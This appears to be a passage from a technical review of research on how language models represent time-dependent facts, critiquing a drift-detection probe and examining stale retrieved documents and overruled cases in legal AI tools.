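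Pushing the model toward a year worked much less well. When Govindan and colleagues amplified the features for 2020 in questions that didn't name a year, the score rose from 0.07 to 0.18, while naming the year in the question gave 0.35. For 2024, amplification raised the score only from 0.08 to 0.09. The expected answers came from the model, so the scores measure whether a date influences an answer, not whether the answer is true. On this evidence, steering toward "2024" would be a poor way to update an answer about Wolf. In another study, Lampinen and colleagues found that steering in the same direction had opposite effects before and after a long conversation.

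The most detailed account is Niwa, Kaneko and Inui's *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026). They used prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" and changed only the year, to 2020, which changes the correct answer from Real Madrid to Juventus. In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, information about the year reached the answer by two routes.

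In the first route, the tokens for "Cristiano Ronaldo" take in information from the year in the early and middle layers. Copying the state at the end of the name from the 2010 prompt into the 2020 prompt raised the score for Real Madrid and lowered the score for Juventus. Scores for his teams in other years hardly changed. A general "2010" vector, estimated from other people, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. The state therefore seems to represent something close to "Ronaldo in 2010" rather than a name with a separate date attached.

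On the second route, the final token reads the year directly, from the middle layers onward. To measure this route, the researchers transferred only what the final token reads from the year. Let D be the score for Real Madrid minus the score for Juventus. The share of the difference that the transfer recovers is

R = (D after transfer − D for 2020) / (D for 2010 − D for 2020).

If D is −4 for 2020 and 4 for 2010, and the transfer raises the 2020 value to −0.8, then R = 3.2/8 = 0.4. The measured averages of R were between 0.37 and 0.49. Freezing the feed-forward blocks at the final token removed almost all of this recovery. The attention heads seem to supply the date, and the feed-forward blocks seem to turn it into a preference for one team.

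The two effects are roughly additive, and both contribute on most questions. The share that comes through the name depends on the type of fact. It was 64–75% of the combined effect for positions that a person held, as in "In 2018, Tom Wolf held the position of", and 20–46% for sports teams.

This is the closest result so far to a signal that depends on the date in the prompt, because the state for the same person changes with the year and favors that year's answer. But Niwa and colleagues used only the years 2010 to 2020, and kept only facts that the model answered correctly for at least two years with different answers. The experiment therefore shows how selection works when it succeeds, and omits the stale answers that a monitor would need to catch. A network could also output "Juventus" for 2020 by ranking it above the other candidates, without marking "Real Madrid" as false. The method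 also takes about 150 times the computation of an ordinary prediction for each example.

### Signals that a fact can change

The probes in *MULAN* (2024) are still the main evidence that hidden states encode whether a fact can change over time. Fierro and colleagues compared mutable facts with fixed facts that have one answer and with fixed facts that have several, such as a country's neighbors. The second comparison matters because a mutable fact, such as who holds an office, also has several correct answers over the years. Across both comparisons and six models, the probes were 74% to 89% accurate, while the wording of the templates alone gave 60% to 64%.

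Two checks make it less likely that the probes learned something else. The first replaced the real label for each type of fact with a random one. For Llama-2, describing the real labels with the probe took 537 bits, while describing the random labels took 4,722, so the real distinction was much easier to find in the hidden states. The second check compared facts about similarly well-known people and places. In one group, the probes were about 85–95% accurate, while a rule based on fame alone would have scored 46%.

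It is less clear whether models use this signal, because Fierro and colleagues didn't edit it. They asked each model to imagine that a fact had changed and then to complete a sentence about it. Llama-2 gave the new answer for 72.5% of mutable facts and 56.6% of fixed facts with a single answer. Five of the six models gave the new answer more often for mutable facts, but the original LLaMA showed the reverse. This suggests that most of these models treat mutable facts differently. The difference could also depend on the kinds of answer involved, since a new employer may be easier to substitute than a new birthplace. Repeating the test with the mutability direction removed would help to show whether models use it.

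### Few interventions on place

Interventions on place are much rarer, and the published ones concern geography or culture, not law. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, found that linear probes could read the coordinates of places and the dates of people and events from Llama-2's hidden states. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tested whether two smaller models use such coordinates by shifting the hidden states of city names toward or away from the true latitude and longitude, as read by a probe. Shifting toward the true location made the models better at naming the city's country, and shifting away made them worse.

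The improvement is the stronger evidence, because almost any damage to a hidden state can make answers worse. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that Chen and colleagues tested only the match with the real map. A more convincing test would move a city to a particular wrong place and check whether the model then names the country there.

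Even that would not show which law applies. Pittsburgh is closer to Columbus than to Philadelphia, but Pennsylvania's recording law applies there. A signal for coordinates could place the caller accurately and still lead the model to the Ohio rule.

*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the case of a user whose prompt omits their location. GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what color a pumpkin is, but "green", the usual color in Japan, when asked about pumpkins there. Across seven models, stating "I live in [country]" in English usually raised the share of locally appropriate answers by at least 10 percentage points compared with asking in the local language without naming a country. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the average gap was 35 points.

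The researchers used patching to find the layers in Gemma 2 where a stated country has its effect. They then built a steering vector v, the average difference between hidden states for contrasting prompts, such as those with and without a country, and added it in those layers:

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. This moved answers toward the local culture without any mention of a country. A vector built from one task, such as choosing a likely first name, also worked on another, such as guessing a person's city. There was even some evidence for a single vector that favors whatever culture goes with the language of the prompt. That would not help with the recording law, because callers in Columbus and Pittsburgh both write in English.

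Two later studies continue this line of work. *YaPO* (2026) patched hidden states from questions that name Egypt or Morocco into versions without the country name, to find the layers where the country matters most. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) steered models through individual features associated with a target culture. Neither study involves legal rules, and Niwa and colleagues list locations among the conditions they have not tested.

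Their method would transfer easily. One prompt could ask whether a caller in Columbus may record a call without telling the other person, and a second could ask the same about Pittsburgh. If copying the model's internal state at "Columbus" into the Pittsburgh prompt changes the answer from no to yes, the model uses something in that internal state to choose the rule. Copying "Cleveland" into the Columbus prompt would again be the control.

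### Why these signals don't amount to a verdict

In 2024, the claim that Mike DeWine is the governor of Ohio is true, but the claim that Tom Wolf is the governor of Pennsylvania is outdated. For a model with a September 2022 cutoff, the same three signals accompany both claims: the year 2024, an office that changes hands and an internal present date of 2022. Term limits aside, a monitor that combined these signals would flag both claims or neither. The signals can therefore indicate when a claim needs checking, but not whether it is still true. Elbadry and colleagues used a probe, patching and steering to look for a signal that separates such cases.

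## A probe trained to detect facts that have changed since training

Elbadry and colleagues trained a linear probe to separate questions whose correct answer had changed since a model's training cutoff from those whose answer had not. In six models, the probe did this with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.95, while methods that measure uncertainty or correctness averaged 0.49 to 0.57. They conclude that models encode this drift along its own direction, at right angles to the directions for correctness and uncertainty, so other detectors miss it. The probe does seem to detect something those detectors miss, but it is much less clear that it detects whether a fact has changed. Many of the results could be the same if it detected only roughly how soon such facts usually change.

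### Questions and classes of answer

The dataset has 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts of four kinds: who heads a government, who coaches a team, who chairs an organization, and who owns a company or other asset. Each question names a year from 2010 to 2026. The list of holders for each fact, with their start and end dates, comes from Wikidata.

A program compared each model's answers with these lists and sorted them into five main classes. The counts below are for Llama-2.

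| Class | Had the answer changed since the cutoff? | Whom the model named | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The right holder | Carney, Bank of England, 2014 | 279 |
| Anachronism | No | A holder who had left before the cutoff | Toshiba as owner of Dynabook, 2020 | 130 |
| Stale recall | Yes | A holder who had left before the cutoff | Tuchel as coach of Paris Saint-Germain, 2026 | 190 |
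| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania, 2024 | 165 |
| Confabulation | Yes | Nobody on the list | Bilić as coach of NK Lokomotiva, 2026 | 864 |

Another 1,611 answers were wrong answers to unchanged questions that didn't count as anachronisms. The remaining 272 fell into other categories or were unusable.

The sorting rule in the paper's appendix limits the label "stale recall" to people who had already left by the cutoff and puts the holder at the cutoff in a separate class. The label is easy to misread because the main text describes it as naming a holder who was correct during training, which sounds like Wolf. Several of the paper's results concern only stale recall, so they don't directly cover Llama-2's answer about Pennsylvania.

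The drift probe is also not meant to catch every outdated answer. If a model names a former owner although its training data covered the sale, the answer is an anachronism, and the probe should not flag it. Models in *ViAdminShift* made the same kind of mistake when they gave Vietnam's old provinces despite having learned of the reform. Anachronisms made up 27% of Llama-2's answers in the anachronism, stale recall and obsolete-current classes, and 68% to 87% for the five newer models. Some of the anachronisms counted here may name a person who took office after the year asked about, so not all of them are outdated.

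The paper also defines drift in two ways. In the main text, a fact has drifted if the officeholder at the cutoff differs from the one in April 2026. In the appendix, a question counts as drifted if its correct answer took office after the cutoff. For Llama-2, "Who governed Pennsylvania in 2018?" is drifted under the main text's definition, because Shapiro has since replaced Wolf, but not under the appendix's, because the correct answer, Wolf, took office before the cutoff. The experiments probably used the appendix's definition, since the paper notes that drifted facts "concentrate in post-cutoff query years by construction". Under that definition, a probe can use the year in the question to predict the label.

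### The probe's results

The probe reads the hidden state at the first meaningful token of the model's answer, so it has access to the whole question and the start of the reply. Elbadry and colleagues trained a probe at every layer and reported the best one. The top five layers differed by at most 0.007 in AUROC, so picking the best hardly inflated the results. The researchers also kept all questions about the same fact together, either in the training set or in the fifth of the data held back for testing. The probe therefore couldn't succeed by memorizing specific changes, such as Pennsylvania getting a new governor.

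The year in the question was a more serious problem. An answer can change only after the cutoff, so on the full dataset a probe can do well by detecting "2025". The researchers therefore trained and tested only on questions about years after the cutoff. They also trained a different probe to distinguish stale recall from confabulation.

| Model | Cutoff | Drift, all years | Drift, later years only | Stale recall or confabulation |
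|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | September 2022 | 0.975 | 0.951 | 0.965 |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 0.973 | 0.929 | 0.990 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 0.959 | 0.932 | 0.987 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | June 2024 | 0.961 | 0.854 | 0.889 |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 0.961 | 0.825 | 0.939 |
| Gemma 2 2B | June 2024 | 0.942 | 0.844 | 0.995 |

The restriction lowered the AUROC by 0.07 on average. It also changed the best layer in five of the six models, for example from layer 10 to layer 33 in the larger Gemma, which suggests that the unrestricted probes had partly relied on date cues.

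The year still helps predict whether an answer has changed, though, because a coach is more likely to have left by 2026 than by 2023. If the restriction works in whole calendar years, Llama-2's questions cover four years, those for Mistral and Llama 3.1 cover three, and those for the other models cover two. The AUROC falls in the same order, from 0.95 to about 0.93 and then to 0.83–0.85. A probe that relied partly on the year would show this pattern, but so might one that had fewer examples to learn from, since Qwen's data contain only 263 wrong answers to drifted questions, compared with 1,219 for Llama-2.

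The best evidence that the probe detects more than the naming of a former officeholder comes from comparing stale recalls with anachronisms. In both classes the model names someone who had left office before the cutoff, but the drift label differs. Llama-2's probe gave stale recalls an average score of +4.09 and anachronisms −5.66, with zero as the dividing line. The gap was at least 4.2 in every model. However, the two classes may also differ in the years and offices they involve. Comparing them within one year and one kind of office would show how much of the gap remains.

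The probe that distinguishes stale recall from confabulation could show which remedy an answer needs. The year is less likely to be a confound here, since both classes come from drifted questions, but fame could be one. Models probably name real former holders of well-known posts and invent names for obscure ones, so the probe might succeed by detecting how familiar the model is with the team or company. Qwen produced only 18 stale recalls in the whole dataset, so its figure of 0.889 is based on very few cases.

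### What a model can expect about its own future

The changes the probe is meant to detect all happened after the training cutoff, so by the two-worlds argument the hidden states can't record them. If the cutoffs are right, the probe must be detecting something already predictable from the model's training and the question.

One candidate is the risk of change. Suppose that the holders of a kind of post stay for T years on average and are equally likely to leave at any moment. The chance that the post has changed hands within t years of the cutoff is then

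P(changed) = 1 − exp(−t/T).

With an average tenure of four years, the chance after three years is 1 − exp(−0.75), or about 53%.

| Years since the cutoff | Average tenure 2 years | 4 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 22% | 5% |
| 2 | 63% | 39% | 10% |
| 3 | 78% | 53% | 14% |
| 4 | 86% | 63% | 18% |

These percentages can be converted into an AUROC, though the paper doesn't do so. If the questions were split equally among the four years and all concerned posts with an average tenure of four years, a classifier that uses only the year would score about 0.67. If instead half the questions were about coaches who stay two years on average and half were about owners who stay twenty, a classifier that ranks the questions by their risk of change would score about 0.85. This second classifier would match the drift probe's result for Qwen and slightly beat its results for both Gemmas,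 without any information about what happened after the cutoff.

The tenures are invented, so this shows only that a score in this range doesn't require knowledge of later events. Real posts offer more clues than two average tenures. Some elections have fixed dates, and Wolf's term limit made a change in Pennsylvania nearly certain. The probe can also learn from its labels how often each kind of post changed hands after the cutoff, even if no fact appears in both the training and test sets. Llama-2's 0.95 is still high for a forecast. Training data from after the stated cutoff could have raised it, as could any regularity in how the dataset paired years with facts.

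The mix of answers also supports this explanation. Of Llama-2's 1,219 wrong answers to drifted questions, 864 (71%) were confabulations. A model that invents a coach for NK Lokomotiva has probably not stored the name of a real one, so it has no stored fact to go out of date. If the test set had a similar mix, an overall AUROC of 0.95 would require at least about 0.93 on the confabulations alone. The probe would then be ranking most of those questions correctly with no outdated fact to detect, which it could do using the year and the kind of post.

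Small models can predict, to some extent, how quickly answers change. *MULAN* found that hidden states separate facts that can change from facts that can't. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) divides 4,031 questions more finely, into twelve classes by how soon the answer is likely to change, from within an hour to never. Given only the question, Qwen 2.5 7B chose the right class 30% of the time and came within one class 60% of the time. Llama 3 8B scored 35% and 61%. The reference labels came from a larger Llama model, which agreed with human annotators on 76% of a sample, so some of the measured accuracy may reflect agreement between related models.

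A model's activations may also encode when it learned something. *Language models' activations linearly encode training-order recency* describes training a small Llama model on one set of made-up entities and then on another. A linear probe could tell which set an entity came from with 90% accuracy, even for entities the probe had not been trained on. If the same happens in ordinary training, a hidden state might indicate whether the holder of a post last changed recently or long ago, which would improve a forecast of the next change.

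Researchers could train an ordinary classifier on the year, the kind of post and the wording to find out how much of the drift probe's score comes from the question alone. Elbadry and colleagues compared their probe with other detectors but not with a classifier like this. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) shows why the comparison can matter. Its 784 questions include obscure facts from before the cutoff, which models usually get wrong, so a question's date no longer reveals whether the model will answer correctly. On Qwen3-1.7B, a probe for correct answers beat the best of four question-only classifiers by only 2.4 percentage points, and on the obscure questions it did 2.5 points worse than the best of them. A probe that predicted whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer had a larger margin, 7.4 points. Hidden states can therefore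 add information beyond the question, but a high probe score alone doesn't show that they have.

### Why the other detectors scored near chance

Elbadry and colleagues tested several other detectors on the same restricted questions. Semantic entropy, in the table below, measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly.

| Detector | Average AUROC for drift |
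|---|---|
| Entropy of the next-token probabilities | 0.53 |
| Semantic entropy over ten answers | 0.54 |
| Probe that predicts semantic entropy | 0.57 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.54 |
| SAPLMA, trained to detect correct answers | 0.53 |
| SAPLMA's network, trained on drift labels | 0.82 |
| The drift probe | 0.89 |

The two SAPLMA rows are the most informative because the same type of network improved from 0.53 to 0.82 when its training labels changed. According to the paper, the low scores occur because drift lies at right angles to correctness and uncertainty, so a method that measures either one can't detect drift.

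The counts suggest a simpler explanation. Llama-2 got most of the unchanged questions wrong too, with only 279 right out of 2,020. Imagine a perfect correctness detector that gives every wrong answer a score of 1 and every right answer a score of 0. Every answer in the three drifted classes is wrong, so each scores 1. When the detector compares a drifted question with an unchanged one, it ranks the drifted one higher only if the model got the unchanged one right. Otherwise the two tie, and a tie counts as half:

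AUROC = 279/2,020 + ½ × 1,741/2,020 ≈ 0.57.

The same calculation gives 0.54 to 0.62 for the other five models. A perfect correctness detector would therefore score almost as low as the real ones did, regardless of how the directions are arranged in the hidden states. Its score would be low because the labels don't match the task.

These counts cover the whole dataset, and the restricted test questions may have had a different mix. The paper also describes the 1,611 other wrong answers to unchanged questions as "training-only". If the test left them out, a perfect correctness detector would score about 0.84 for Llama-2, and the real detectors' low scores would be more informative. The test seems to have included them, because the published error margins are too narrow for the number of questions that would otherwise remain.

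Users need to know whether an answer is wrong, so a detector that flagged both "Wolf" and an invented coach would be useful even with an AUROC of 0.57 for drift. Comparing stale answers with correct ones would be fairer, and the paper's entropy figures for that comparison are more encouraging than its headline result. Average entropy was 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for stale recalls and 2.93 for confabulations. The model was more confident in about 31% of stale recalls than in the median correct answer, and this share would be 50% if confidence carried no information. Confidence is still a poor filter, since 55% of stale recalls went unflagged at the paper's chosen threshold.

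### Is drift independent of correctness and uncertainty?

Elbadry and colleagues use five tests to argue for a separate drift direction. For comparison, they trained probes for correctness and uncertainty as well as drift.

- They measured the cosine between the probes' weight vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The largest, ignoring sign, was 0.136 and the median was 0.033.
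- They compared the probes' scores across questions. Drift scores had correlations of −0.02 to −0.12 with correctness scores and of at most 0.20, ignoring sign, with uncertainty scores.
- They removed the correctness and uncertainty directions from every hidden state and trained a new drift probe. Its AUROC changed by at most 0.001.
- They removed ten directions for correctness or ten for uncertainty, finding each after removing the previous ones. The drift AUROC changed by at most 0.012 for correctness and 0.007 for uncertainty.
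- They replaced the trained probes with plain differences between averages, as in mass-mean probing, and compared those directions.

The small cosines are weaker evidence than they look. In a space with d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d. For Llama-2, d is 4,096, which gives 1/64, or about 0.016. Nearly any two unrelated directions are therefore almost perpendicular, and a cosine of 0.03 needs no special explanation. Llama-2's cosine of 0.136 between drift and correctness is almost nine times the typical magnitude, which suggests a slight overlap.

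A small cosine also doesn't rule out a close relationship. The scores of the correctness and uncertainty probes were clearly related, with correlations down to −0.40, but the cosines between their weights were at most 0.15. Kazei used different methods to build three refusal directions, which lay 50 to 81 degrees apart (cosines of 0.64 to 0.16). Pushing a hidden state along any of the three turned most wrong answers into the opening words of a refusal. The cosine also depends on the prompts used to find the directions. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built directions for a model's sense of being tested. Two directions from the same pair of prompt wordings had a cosine of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions from different pairs.

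The removal tests are better evidence. If the drift probe were actually detecting correctness, removing the correctness directions should have lowered its score. The score barely changed, so the probe probably doesn't depend on those directions. But a network can spread the same information over many directions, so the tests would be stronger with a measurement of how well a new probe could still detect correctness after the ten removals.

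The comparison of averages gave the least clear-cut result. Llama-2's drift direction had a cosine of 0.60 with its uncertainty direction, although the caption above those numbers describes drift as orthogonal to both other directions "under either method". The main text reports overlaps of up to 0.60 and attributes them to features such as unfamiliar names, which shift the averages for several properties at once and which a trained probe learns to ignore.

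Together, the tests are reasonable evidence that the probe detects something other than correctness or confidence, but they don't show what it detects. An estimate of whether a fact has changed, based on the year and the kind of post, would also be largely independent of whether the model's answer is right, so it could pass all these tests.

### The same question put to models with different cutoffs

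Elbadry and colleagues put identical questions to pairs of models to show that the probe's score reflects the model rather than the question. The questions concerned facts that had changed between the two models' training cutoffs, such as, for Llama-2 and Qwen 2.5, who governs Pennsylvania. Each model's own probe scored the question. In all twelve pairs, the probe on the model with the earlier cutoff gave the higher score on 97.5% to 99.8% of questions. The later model's probe alone flagged the question in at most 0.2% of cases.

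The researchers conclude that this rules out every explanation based on the question, because only the model changed. But the probe also changed, since each one was trained on its own model's labels, which depend on the cutoff.

A classifier that uses only the year would pass the same test. If the average tenure is again four years, then for a question about 2025 the classifier would put the risk of change at 53% for Llama-2, whose cutoff was about three years earlier, and at 22% for Qwen, whose cutoff was about one year earlier. Llama-2 would get the higher score on every such question, whether or not the post had changed hands, so the classifier would score 100%. The simplest rival explanation therefore predicts near-perfect results. These results are also better than one might expect, given that Qwen's probe misranks about 15% of pairs within its own test.

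The missing control is a set of facts that did not change between the two cutoffs. Mike DeWine was governor of Ohio throughout that period, so "Who governs Ohio in 2025?" would be a suitable question. A probe that detected change would give both models low scores, whereas one that relied on the year would still score Llama-2 higher.

In the comparison of one pair of models, at least one of the probes had probably seen some of the test facts in training, so memorized labels could have helped it. The comparison used 985 questions, but a fifth of the whole dataset is only about 700.

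A chart in the paper shows the probe's score staying well below zero for facts that last changed before the cutoff and crossing zero near the cutoff. The chart can't show whether the probe is responding to the date of the change or to the year in the question, because the two rise together. If the correct holder took office in 2025, for example, the question must be about 2025 or later.

### Following the year through the network and pushing on drift

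Elbadry and colleagues also used patching to trace how the year in a question affects the answer. They ran pairs of prompts that differed only in the year and copied internal states from the first run into the second. Copying the state at the year restored the first run's answer almost completely in the first half of the network but hardly at all in later layers, so the information had moved elsewhere by then. In Llama-2 and Mistral, it had moved to the name of the country, team or company, where copying restored 106% and 94% of the answer's advantage, respectively. In the other four models, copying the state at the name never restored more than about 1%.

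In those four models, the information went to the last token before the answer, which the researchers attribute to chat formats that insert several tokens between the question and the reply. Copying the last token's final-layer state restores the answer in every model, but this is nearly guaranteed because the network computes the answer from that state. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui found both routes active in models of similar size, so the split may be less clean than it appears here. In either case, the patching shows how a model uses the year to select an office-holder when it answers correctly, but reveals little about how it would represent a change it never learned of.

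Another measurement compared stale recalls with confabulations by recording how much each feed-forward block added to the score of the chosen answer. The two profiles correlated at 0.82 to 0.997 across the layers. The paper concludes that the network retrieves outdated and invented names identically, and that this explains why confidence can't separate them. "Identically" is too strong, since the two classes differed in average entropy and a probe separated them with an average AUROC of 0.96. The comparison also needs a profile for correct answers, because if that looks the same, the similarity may only reflect how these networks produce any name.

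Finally, the researchers tested whether the models use a drift direction. They steered with the difference between the average hidden states for stale recalls and for correct answers on questions about heads of government, rather than with the probe's own weights. This direction separates wrong answers from right ones as well as changed facts from unchanged ones.

Removing the direction changed none of 300 answers in Llama-2, 10 of 237 in the smaller Gemma, 23 of 258 in Mistral and 21 of 275 in Llama 3.1, so these models hardly rely on it when they answer.

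Adding the direction in large amounts had more effect. In five models, adding it at the length of the average hidden state lowered the outdated answer's score by 1.7 to 6.5 points. The current holder's score rose by 4.0 in the larger Gemma but by only 0.03 in Llama-2. These holders took office after the cutoff, so the models can't have learned that they hold the post, but may know them from earlier roles. Shapiro, for example, had been attorney general. The same change also lowered the scores of invented answers and, in three of the five models, correct ones. Elbadry and colleagues conclude that the direction reflects competition between possible holders rather than staleness in particular. It may be more general still, pushing the model away from whatever it was about to say. Random vectors of the same length would be a useful control.

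### Open questions about scale and unexpected changes

The paper acknowledges that it covers only clear-cut changes in four well-documented kinds of fact, so gradual shifts, such as those in scientific opinion, would need other tests. It also notes that training the probe requires labeled examples of drift. The models tested have at most 9 billion parameters, and the paper leaves open whether the result holds for the largest models. It also says that using the drift signal to trigger a document search keeps accuracy about the same at lower cost, but gives no figures.

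*When Facts Change* (Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, 2026) found that smaller models rarely detected conflicts between older and newer facts, while larger models detected them but gave answers that didn't follow their own judgments about which facts can change. A larger model might therefore contain more signal for a probe to detect, even if its answers are no better. Nobody seems to have published a replication of the drift probe, at any scale, since its paper appeared in May 2026.

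A replication could test changes that nobody could have foreseen at the cutoff, such as a chair's sudden death in office. Researchers would match each changed post with an unchanged one of the same kind, in the same year, whose holder had served about as long and seemed equally secure. The hidden states can't contain information about these changes, so a drift probe should score about 0.5. A clearly higher score would suggest a leak, such as training data from after the stated cutoff. The probe could still do well on foreseeable changes, such as the end of Wolf's second term, and its output would help a monitor decide which answers to look up.

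## Systems that answer from documents

A search can supply news of changes after the training cutoff, which hidden states can't contain. Many chatbots and legal research tools now use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search program finds documents related to the question and adds their text to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. A report of Josh Shapiro's inauguration would let a model with a 2022 cutoff name the right governor. But the search may instead return a 2018 article about Governor Wolf, and the stale answer then comes from the document.

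### Outdated documents that override correct answers

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) measured how often an outdated document makes a model abandon a correct answer. The researchers collected 317 reversals from dated official sources: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One legal reversal of this kind came in 2024, when the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and ended four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies.

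The researchers first asked each question without documents and kept the ones the model answered correctly. They then asked those questions again with a document that supported an outdated answer. The poisoning rate is the share of these correct answers that became wrong.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
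| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 26% | 11% | 13% |

GPT-5.5 answered 92% to 100% of the questions correctly without documents, so its ability to give the current answer did little to prevent errors in medicine when it was given documents. Its software and policy figures come from only 18 and 15 questions, respectively.

The prompt behind this table labeled the outdated text "most current" and told the model to follow it over prior knowledge. When the label gave only the year and the prompt had no such instruction, the two smaller models' rates ranged from 15% to 44% across the four fields. Those figures are closer to ordinary use, though each "document" was a single line with a recommendation. A real web page might include a notice that newer guidance has replaced it, or have so much other material that the recommendation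 is hard to find.

The models followed current documents just as readily. For each of the six open models tested on the 87 medical questions, current documents corrected 97% to 100% of the wrong answers and made no correct answer wrong. The models could generally use retrieved text, but they often failed to tell whether a document still applied.

### Why the end date matters

In a second experiment, Ahmed and colleagues kept the document fixed and changed only the date on which the model had to answer. For 50 reversals, the first date fell while the old recommendation was still valid and the second fell after its replacement. A model should give the old answer on the first date and the new answer on the second. The score is

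G = (share of old answers while valid) − (share of old answers afterward),

which is 1 for a model that always switches correctly and 0 for one that ignores the date.

| Model | Dates only | End date stated in a sentence | End date stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

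Ahmed and colleagues conclude that large models can use information about validity but don't reliably infer it from dates. A model given dates alone has to recall when the recommendation changed, which it may never have learned, while a model given the end date in the prompt only has to compare two dates. Either way, a document's publication date is a poor substitute for the end of its valid time, which a temporal database would store.

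The researchers also patched the hidden states of the two large models. Copying the state at the answering date from the "still valid" prompt into the "outdated" prompt moved Llama-3.1-70B's preference toward the old answer by 7.82 points, while changing the date in the prompt moved it by 7.78. The two results were almost certain to match, because patching the first layer is effectively the same as changing the date in the prompt.

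By layer 39, about 75% of the effect had reached the final token, mainly through attention heads. A group of heads in that layer reproduced 39% of the effect on this task, 36% on ordinary date comparisons and 35% on comparisons of a number with a threshold. These heads therefore seem to compare quantities in general, so a monitor could not use their activity to detect stale claims. The patching also used at most 20 items per model, all of which the model already handled correctly.

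Ahmed and colleagues came closer to detecting stale answers with a linear probe. Before the model answered without documents, the probe used the model's hidden state to predict whether the answer would be current or superseded. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's AUROC was 0.63 in medicine but 0.32 in law, which is worse than guessing. The legal test had only 36 items, so it shows little beyond the probe's failure on that test.

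Asking the model whether a document was outdated didn't solve the problem either. Llama-3.1-8B labeled all 87 outdated medical recommendations "superseded", but also 39 of the 87 current ones. When told to follow the outdated text, it failed 35 of the 53 questions it could answer correctly without documents. Steering Qwen's hidden states toward the current answer corrected at most 2 of 14 medical answers and 1 of 14 legal ones, no better than steering in random directions.

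A change to the search step helped somewhat. A re-ranker is a program that reorders search results before the model sees them. This one scored each document d for a question q as

s = 0.5 × similarity(d, q) + 0.5 × recency(d) + 0.1 × supersession(d),

where recency runs from 0 for the oldest document to 1 for the newest, and the last term is 1 if the text contains explicit language about superseding. With accurate dates, poisoning fell by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. For GPT-4o on legal questions, for example, it fell from 70% to 61%, so most of the problem remained. With incorrect dates, the re-ranker never chose the current document.

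Ranking by recency could also make out-of-place answers more common. Suppose a caller in Pittsburgh asks about recording a call. The search finds an older Pennsylvania guide with a similarity of 0.9 and a newer Ohio guide with 0.8. If these are the oldest and newest results, the Pennsylvania guide scores 0.45 after the recency adjustment and the Ohio guide scores 0.9, so the Ohio guide ranks higher. To prevent this, the system would need to filter by jurisdiction before considering age.

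### Legal research tools and overruled cases

Commercial legal tools have better records to search, since their owners also run citators. In spring 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 questions to three of these tools (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2024). Some of the vendors had advertised that their products avoided or eliminated hallucinations. Seventy of the questions concerned differences between jurisdictions or changes in the law.

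The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or "misgrounded". An incorrect answer contained any false information. A misgrounded answer was correct, but its citations didn't support it or didn't apply. This definition covers more than invented cases, since it includes a true statement that cites an overruled case as support.

They also looked for the causes of each hallucination. One category, "inapplicable authority", covers sources from the wrong jurisdiction or court, sources about the wrong statute, and overruled cases. The last column below is the product of the first two figures.

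| Tool | Answers with a hallucination | Of these, involving inapplicable authority | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 17% | 38% | about 6% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 33% | 23% | about 8% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 17% | 34% | about 6% |

The category mixes stale and out-of-place sources, so these figures can't show which was more common. The questions were also deliberately hard, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test, so the rates are best read as past results rather than estimates of current performance.

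In a trial run, Lexis+ AI gave *Casey*'s undue-burden test as current law two years after *Dobbs* overturned *Casey*. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which describes *Casey*, and took the rule from that description. No court had overturned *Reynolds*, and it had a positive symbol in Shepard's, so checking only the cited case would not have revealed the error. Ask Practical Law AI made the same mistake, even though the three articles it drew on all discussed the reversal of *Roe* and *Casey*.

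Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing any case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software wrote the text first and then removed citations to red-flagged cases. If so, readers saw the outdated rule without the flag that would have warned them about it. The same tool once stated that Nebraska's supreme court had reversed the U.S. Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which a state court has no power to do.

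Newer work has paid much attention to invented cases. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a public database of more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide that involve AI-fabricated material. *Benchmarking Legal Hallucination Detection* inserts errors into excerpts from legal briefs to test systems that verify citations. Dahlberg (2026), in *Grounded Legal Research in ChatGPT*, describes how lawyers can connect ChatGPT to CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, and check every citation in a brief. Such a lookup quickly exposes a case that doesn't exist, but *Casey* and *Reynolds* would both pass because they are real.

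### Citators without human editors

To flag *Casey* as overruled, a system needs information about how later courts have treated it. Human editors supply that information for the main commercial citators, and several groups have tested whether language models could supply it instead.

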